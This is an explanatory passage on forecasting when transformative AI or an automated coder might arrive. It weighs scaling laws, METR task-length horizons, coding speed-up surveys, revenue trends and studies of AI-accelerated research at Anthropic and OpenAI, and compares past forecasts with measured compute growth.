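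In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in small models and present in large ones. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, quotes their criterion that a model scores at random until a certain scale and then well above random. Examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a passage in which they wrote that many other abilities improve smoothly, some get worse with scale, and others never rise above chance in any model.

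A sudden jump in test scores is hard to forecast because a flat line of failures doesn't indicate when it will end. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

If a sum has a ten-digit answer and errors in different digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

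| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who counts only fully correct multi-digit answers sees almost no improvement while the model's accuracy on each digit goes from 50% to 70%, and then sees a steep rise. Someone who had measured accuracy on each digit could have predicted that rise.

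For addition, this works because we know the steps and how many there are. Nobody has a similar list of steps for running a research project, so a forecaster doesn't know which smooth quantity to measure or how high it must go. Some jumps also remain after a change of metric, according to work that Lourie and colleagues cite.

Better scoring can't predict changes in how people use a model either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models' ability to add large numbers jumped when people prompted them to work step by step, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. The 2023 argument explains many jumps well, but it helps predict a jump only if someone has already found the right smooth measure.

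### Predicting test scores from compute

Researchers can now predict some test scores quite accurately over short distances. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. They fitted the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The fit used training runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the team checked it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 tests the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. Their formula therefore applies only once a skill has begun to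 appear.

Forecast errors tend to be larger when extrapolating over more compute. Patel and colleagues used early stages of one model's training to predict its scores after 18 times more compute. The standard compute-based method had a typical error of 5.5 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 2.4 for their own measure. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used data from the Pythia family of models, covering about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their compute-based forecasts of the largest model's success on mathematics problems became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of it. At the recent 5-fold yearly growth, training compute increases by two orders of magnitude in a little under three years.

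Performance on many tests doesn't follow a simple formula as models scale. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend. Some of the irregularity came from the experimental setup. On one reading test, a set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses. The 39% therefore describes one set of experiments and doesn't estimate the share of all skills that are predictable.

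A formula can also become outdated. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of what they expected. On competition mathematics, the curve kept rising over time. A forecaster who treated its value of 54% correct at 10²⁴ FLOP as a permanent limit would have been too pessimistic.

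These results support forecasts a few years ahead for skills that models already have to some degree. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* similarly argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for such tasks and much weaker for tasks AI can't yet do. It predicts that the tasks AI can't yet do will account for most of AI's future economic value. Under the conversions used for the biological anchors, Grok 4's training compute was still three to six orders of magnitude short of Cotra's median requirement. That gap is much larger than any over which researchers have shown test scores to be predictable.

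### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to link a model's loss to the work it could do without predicting test scores. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how low the loss must be before a judge can't tell the model's writing from a person's over the length of a whole task. They reason that if a model can write scientific papers as good as a scientist's, it could do much of a scientist's work.

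Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token is slightly more likely to have come from one than from the other. For an ideal judge, who knows all the probabilities, the average evidence per token equals the model's reducible loss, r, as long as the floor in the scaling law is the true unpredictability of human text. Starting from even odds, an ideal judge needs about 1.76/r tokens on average to become 90% confident. A human judge misses most of the evidence and needs more tokens by some "slowdown factor" S. The length of text that a person can't reliably identify is then

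k ≈ 1.76 × S / r

In Epoch AI's interactive model, a scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long and the median for S is 53. With these values, the formula requires r to be about 0.017. Chinchilla's training took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Hoffmann's law gives it a reducible loss of about 0.25, which is 15 times too high. Because the reducible loss shrinks only as C^(−0.15), a 15-fold reduction takes about 50 million times more compute, or 3 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2022 methods.

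The table repeats the calculation for the 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown factor, which come from a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed | Training compute needed (FLOP, 2022 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 10³⁶ |
| 53 | 0.017 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 290 | 0.09 | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The estimated compute requirement varies by more than nine orders of magnitude depending on the slowdown factor, which nobody had measured. Ten times more compute makes the text that is indistinguishable from human writing only 1.4 times longer, so a tenfold error in the slowdown factor or the task length changes the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The task length is also uncertain, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

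Barnett and Besiroglu call the result an upper bound because a model can be competent without being a good imitation. For example, a program that plays Go far better than any human is easy to distinguish from a human player. Developers may also find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than imitating people requires. A commenter on Barnett's essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* called human imitation a very inefficient way to train powerful AI and expected about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4's to be enough. Barnett replied that his own estimate was already a few orders of magnitude below the bound, at around 10³² FLOP using 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

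Epoch AI made a similar correction by reducing every requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original value. A requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. With this correction, the model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. The five-sevenths factor is a judgement about how much less compute other methods might need and doesn't follow from the theory.

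The bound can also be too low, because a human judge may miss flaws that an ideal judge would use to tell the model from a person. A human judge could accept a paper that reads well but contains a subtle mistake, and the model would then pass the test without having a scientist's ability. Barnett and Besiroglu reduce this problem by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time, but a better-equipped judge has a lower slowdown factor, which raises the compute requirement.

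A second weakness is that the calculation depends on a very precise estimate of the loss floor. It requires a reducible loss of 0.017 when the total loss is nearly 2, so an error of 0.02 in the floor would be larger than the entire reducible loss. The fitted floor may also partly reflect the limits of a particular model design, not just the unpredictability of human writing. Barnett and Besiroglu relied on Hoffmann's original fit, and a year later Besiroglu and others found mistakes in it.

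The scaling law would also have to hold for almost eight orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and for scientific writing as well as internet text. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that the formula doesn't include data quality. If developers have already used nearly all the scientific papers, more web text could keep lowering the average loss without making a model better at science. Research also involves running experiments. Barnett replies that a genuinely good paper has to come from a process that includes them. But a model can't learn the result of an experiment by imitating how people write about it.

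Researchers could test parts of the method, which is an advantage over biological anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown factor by showing volunteers a text word by word and recording how soon they could tell whether a person had written it. They also suggested estimating the compute needed for chess and Go and comparing it with what developers had used. They had done neither when they published, and Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

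### Missing data on the leading models

The studies of test scores mostly use models whose developers publish the training compute, but forecasters care most about the leading commercial models, which often have no published figure. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems and found both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for only seven.

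| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With a compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Dropping these systems from an analysis would bias it towards older models and more open developers. Estimating the missing values from test scores would be circular.

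One can still draw a line through the seven points, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from compute, because developers also improved their algorithms and data over the same period and let models do more computation per task. The time horizons all come from one organisation, METR, so a flaw in its tests would affect all seven points. When METR revised its tests, the gaps between models also changed. Costa's comparison of seven systems implies that if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it would be about 2.3 times as long on the new one.

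The sample isn't a complete list of AI systems, and developers' private records are presumably much better. Outsiders can still plot time horizons against release dates without compute figures. But they can't infer from that trend alone how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. Very little public data supports a claim that the best models' horizons grow by a certain factor for each tenfold increase in compute.

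### Compute spent after pretraining

Scaling laws for loss were designed for pretraining, which developers now follow with large amounts of reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. The goal is correct answers rather than low loss on ordinary text, which helps explain why loss ranked Patel's reasoning models so poorly.

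A forecaster could try to account for training after pretraining by multiplying pretraining compute by some factor, but the factor would depend on the skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models with only pretraining were already close to the best scores that further training achieved on a test of broad knowledge, but far below them on competition mathematics and following instructions. The same further training therefore counts as a small increase in effective compute for broad knowledge and a very large one for the other two skills.

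Models can also use more compute at run time, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the number of attempts changes the scaling law. They plotted −ln of the success rate on GSM8K and split it, as is done with loss, into a floor and a reducible part. Ten times more pretraining compute cut the reducible part by about 24% when a model had one attempt and by about 58% when it had ten thousand. Krajewski and colleagues similarly found that extra attempts at programming problems helped more when the model had more training compute. A forecaster therefore cannot estimate the effects of training and run-time compute separately and multiply them.

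Repeated attempts help most when the right one is easy to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program, but choosing the best of 10,000 research plans may be as hard as writing a good one. A high success rate over many attempts is therefore weaker evidence of ability in research than in mathematics.

The GSM8K results also show that an extrapolated limit can mislead. Schaeffer's fit for a single attempt levels off at about 14% of problems solved, however much compute goes into pretraining. The errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that their larger models solved more than half of the same kind of problems, with at most about twice the compute of Schaeffer's largest model. This is probably mainly because a tenth of their training data was mathematical reasoning. The 14% limit therefore applied only to one family of models and its training data.

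Costa warns that testing every system with the same run-time budget can understate some systems' abilities or change their order. A large budget, however, can make a system look capable of work that it does too expensively for anyone to use. A compute requirement for AGI therefore needs to include the amount of reinforcement learning and the run-time cost per task as well as the pretraining compute. Two developers could build equally capable systems with very different amounts of pretraining, and a forecaster who looked only at pretraining would conclude that they had met different requirements.

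## Task length, coding speed-up and revenue as thresholds

A threshold in FLOP is hard to check against today's models, because their training compute doesn't show how close they are to human ability. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tried thresholds based on what AI can do and earn. Its forecasters asked how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, how much it would have to speed them up first, and how much revenue it would be earning by then.

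### How METR fits a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks. By March 2026 the set had grown to about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempted every task eight times.

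For each model, METR fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for p = 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. With β = 1 it would be 3 hours.

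METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The original estimate was seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 revision, the new tasks and data raised the growth estimate to about 10-fold a year. Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, or about 7-fold growth a year.

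OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in March 2026, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Longer horizons for newer models are mostly extrapolated from other test scores.

### Errors in the measurement

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed its limits in a note for METR. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. They are about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

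Long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but METR has few of them, and none takes more than 30 hours. A statistician who works with METR said in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. Researchers estimated the times for the rest. METR thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, based on tasks that have both an estimate and a measured time. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, which makes the best models look better than they are.

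The shape of the curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its scores improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better scores on short tasks allowed a steeper curve that crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the tasks METR has published lowers the model's horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because it did very well on a handful of published AI research tasks.

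Such errors have a limited effect on the forecast date of a milestone. If a horizon is too high by a factor of two, the forecast is early by one doubling time, or about four to seven months. Kwa similarly argues that METR can estimate the slope of the trend well, even though it can't measure any one model precisely, because the horizons span several orders of magnitude.

### How long a task is long enough?

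METR's scale doesn't include the horizon of a human professional, so a forecaster has to choose what task length counts as human-level work. Kwa doubts that horizons of months or years have a clear meaning. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take a person months involve other people. METR has no tasks that could show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

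As long as the trend stays exponential, disagreement over the right task length has a limited effect on the forecast date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the same results and estimates when each reaches a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years of work.

| Growth of the horizon | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
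| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

On the steady exponential curve, a task-length target 1,500 times longer is reached less than four years later. The choice of curve affects the arrival date about as much as the choice of target, and the four curves fit the past data equally well. Kwa replied in the discussion that METR has results going back to 2019, and guessed that steady or slightly accelerating growth would fit the full record best. Refitting the curves to all the data still did not show which of the four fits best.

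### From a required horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model forecasts milestones including the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The model still bases its forecasts on effective compute, and it uses the time horizon to set how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires.

The forecaster starts with the current horizon and how much effective compute it now takes to double it, then chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The last input is a number that the model calls the doubling difficulty growth factor, d here. If the next doubling takes E orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later one takes d times as much as the one before, n doublings take

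E × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

or simply E × n if d is 1. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute, including the help that AI gives to AI research, until it reaches the total.

A simplified version, in which effective compute grows steadily, shows how much each choice matters. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and the next doubling takes four months. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 11 doublings away, and a horizon of three working years is 12.6 doublings away.

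| d | Years until the horizon is 1 working year | 3 working years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 7.7 | Never |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his 80% requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified version, this change brings the forecast forward by half a year if d is 1, and by two months or less if d is 0.9 or below. Kokotajlo's median moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Lifland, who chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

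Watching a model with a horizon of hours do real programming gives some evidence of how long a horizon a model would need to fully replace a programmer. But this evidence is an impression, and nobody has measured the required length. If forecasters lower the threshold whenever a new model does well, good results make the forecast date earlier in two ways, by raising the trend and by lowering the threshold.

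The growth factor d matters much more than the requirement. Kwa noted that changing d alone can move the model's date for the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value. The main argument for a value below 1 is that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no maximum task length, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. That is reasonable as an argument about where the trend ends up, but a forecaster can't use it to work out when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

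By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in the method. Their next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If none does, the model can still produce a date as long as d is below 1, as the last column of the table shows. That date depends only on the current pace and d.

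### Coding speed-up

The August update preferred another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies. If u is the uplift, engineers without AI have u = 1, so the forecasters track the excess, u − 1, and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. With an uplift of u₀ today, a doubling time of T months and a threshold of U, the wait is

T × log₂[(U − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

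Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 5x | 10 | June 2027 |
| Threshold of 100x | 33 | May 2029 |
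| Uplift of 4x today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04x today | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 5x to 100x delays the date by 23 months. This is an improvement on compute requirements, for which a serious range covers ten or more orders of magnitude. The choice of growth curve also matters less because few doublings are left. The wait would fall from 21 months to 18 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and rise to 25 if each took 10% more. The same changes in the horizon example moved the date by years.

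Much of the uncertainty now lies in the size of today's uplift, which researchers can measure but have so far measured badly. Kokotajlo took his approximate lower bound of 1.04x from a METR experiment in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The results ranged from 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought they were too low because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to take part. METR also warned that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

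At the other end, the average answer in an April 2026 survey at Anthropic was 4x. Lifland and colleagues noted that answers there had risen from 1.25x in seven months. Taken literally, this means the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was above the company's long-term trend. They expected employees to exaggerate but argued, correctly, that a constant exaggeration wouldn't explain the growth. However, the exaggeration may also have grown as enthusiasm for the tools spread. METR had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

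The 20x threshold is also partly a judgement. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in the median case, but the forecasters lowered it because AI can get coding work done even if it is less efficient than people. Using 32x would move the date to September 2028.

### Revenue

Revenue is the third way to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. AI that can replace programmers should be worth a great deal to customers, so a forecaster can estimate how much a company with such AI would earn, then use the company's revenue growth to estimate when it will reach that level. The advantages of revenue are that companies count it carefully and that customers pay for useful work rather than test scores.

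Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10-fold a year and had kept growing at that rate past $10 billion. The leading companies' combined revenue grew more slowly, but its growth was speeding up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) put that growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If a forecaster's revenue threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves by one year at Anthropic's rate and by two years at the leading companies' 2024 rate.

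The trend can't last long at the faster rate. From $10 billion, four more years of 10-fold annual growth would bring one company's revenue to roughly world economic output. Revenue also depends on prices, and Todd points out that competition from free models can hold prices well below what the work is worth. A company could therefore have an Automated Coder and earn only modest revenue. It could also keep the system for its own use and not sell it.

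Each of the three forecasters decided how much weight to give the horizon, uplift and revenue methods. They were surprised that the methods gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the thresholds without seeing the other results. The forecasters' overall forecasts in August, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, still differed widely.

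| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's study of Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence changed all three forecasts. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

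According to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part at first.

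Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also cautioned that the figure could mislead, since the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade and not to messier work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger. Employees using the best internal model made a much larger claim, putting their productivity at about 12 times normal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

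OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's data, frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the same index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, not double. However, the two periods overlap, and a company catching up with its rivals, as Anthropic was, can show faster growth than the field as a whole.

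Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that it implied AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That much acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

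Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires far more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. If research speed were proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute, AI would have to multiply labour by about 2.9 to speed up research 1.7-fold with the same computers.

All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The forecasters defined this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had earlier put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

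The forecasters' simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement gave one of the earliest dates, and an exponential fitted to employees' reported speed-up gave the latest. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated histories with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves less weight because it comes from the few runs in which the model happened to be right. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions. The move to 2027 therefore comes mostly from a faster measured pace and very little from a better idea of the threshold.

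### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Other data from inside AI companies led to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

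In a November update with the same main title, OpenAI measured how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

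In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures to attack forecasts based on METR's trend. He calculated that agents at OpenAI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, the figure was about nine minutes. Extending METR's trend with newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario's figure was too high by a factor of more than 100.

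Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It times skilled professionals who are new to the task, but an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that it leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

A more important reply is that a constant gap delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or a little under two years at 4.3 months each. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had already argued that the published 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. Correcting this delayed its forecasts by roughly a year if growth is accelerating and by 20 months if it is steady. METR staff disputed the correction, and one who had built a similar model found 80% horizons twice as long as the published ones.

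Naam replies that the gap isn't constant, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The table gives a rough check by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's published success rates for the two ranges of task length, treating the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
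| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows come from the same four percentages. Agents became much better at long tasks, which raised the 50% horizon about as fast as METR's trend. But the fitted curve also became flatter, so the 80% horizon hardly moved. That horizon is far shorter than the tasks used in the fit and is very sensitive to small errors. If agents had succeeded at 34% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 20 minutes and its doubling time about 10 months. Success on the shortest tasks may also be limited by factors that have little to do with length, since some requests are unclear or impossible.

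*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. If the new tasks are harder than earlier ones of the same length, the figures understate how much the agents have improved. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is less like real work.

AI can also speed up work a lot even when its horizons are short. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was accelerating their research mainly by assisting people and much less by working alone. An engineer who has to correct an agent every half hour may still finish in half the time. Naam's data are therefore strong evidence against forecasts that treat METR's horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to AI, but much weaker evidence against a twofold acceleration. On the acceleration, he cites the economists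 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff comes closer to measuring the Automated Coder, because that milestone is defined by what a company would give up to keep its AI. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents must make the remaining 60% at least 1.67 times as productive, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x. On the same assumption, his 20x threshold corresponds to being willing to give up 95% of the team.

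The survey records opinions, and people are poor judges of their own speed-up. The opinions are also about the present team, whose human members still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though some pretraining specialists said agents had helped develop a few. The last 5% of the work may consist mostly of coming up with such ideas. If AI improves more slowly at choosing what to try than at writing code, the uplift will stop doubling every five months before it reaches 20x.

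## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Only parts of a forecast of AGI's date can be scored before AGI arrives. Cotra's 2020 report is well suited to this because it gives separate estimates for the growth of compute, the pace of algorithmic progress and the compute required. Her median date was about 2050, or 2053 according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Davidson's 2023 model added AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median to 2043. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022, and by 2026 Alexander thought most of the dates under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

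### How fast effective compute grew

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. The table uses the figures in Alexander's account, which also covers Cotra. The expected rate for physical compute is the total divided by the rate for algorithms.

| | Expected growth a year | Later estimate | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.3 |
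| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 2.3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 3.0 |

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how fast spending would rise and computing would get cheaper. They did not account for developers making training runs longer. About three-quarters of their error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithmic progress.

Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one, but not on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Her adjustment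 accounts for about a third of the error in the algorithmic rate, and the rest was already in the 1.7-fold figure.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* suggests another reason, which is that some gains grow with scale. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, does little at small scale but became crucial in large language models. A rate of progress measured on a small image classifier would not include such gains.

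The later estimates are uncertain too. If physical compute grew 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, algorithms account for only about 60% of the error. If algorithms also improved 10-fold a year, Ho's best guess, their share goes back up to nearly 80%. Effective compute clearly grew faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, but how much of the error was due to algorithms depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that researchers measure worst. Cotra's reason for caution may still be right, because nobody has observed how fast the compute needed to train a transformative model is falling.

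### Was only one parameter wrong?

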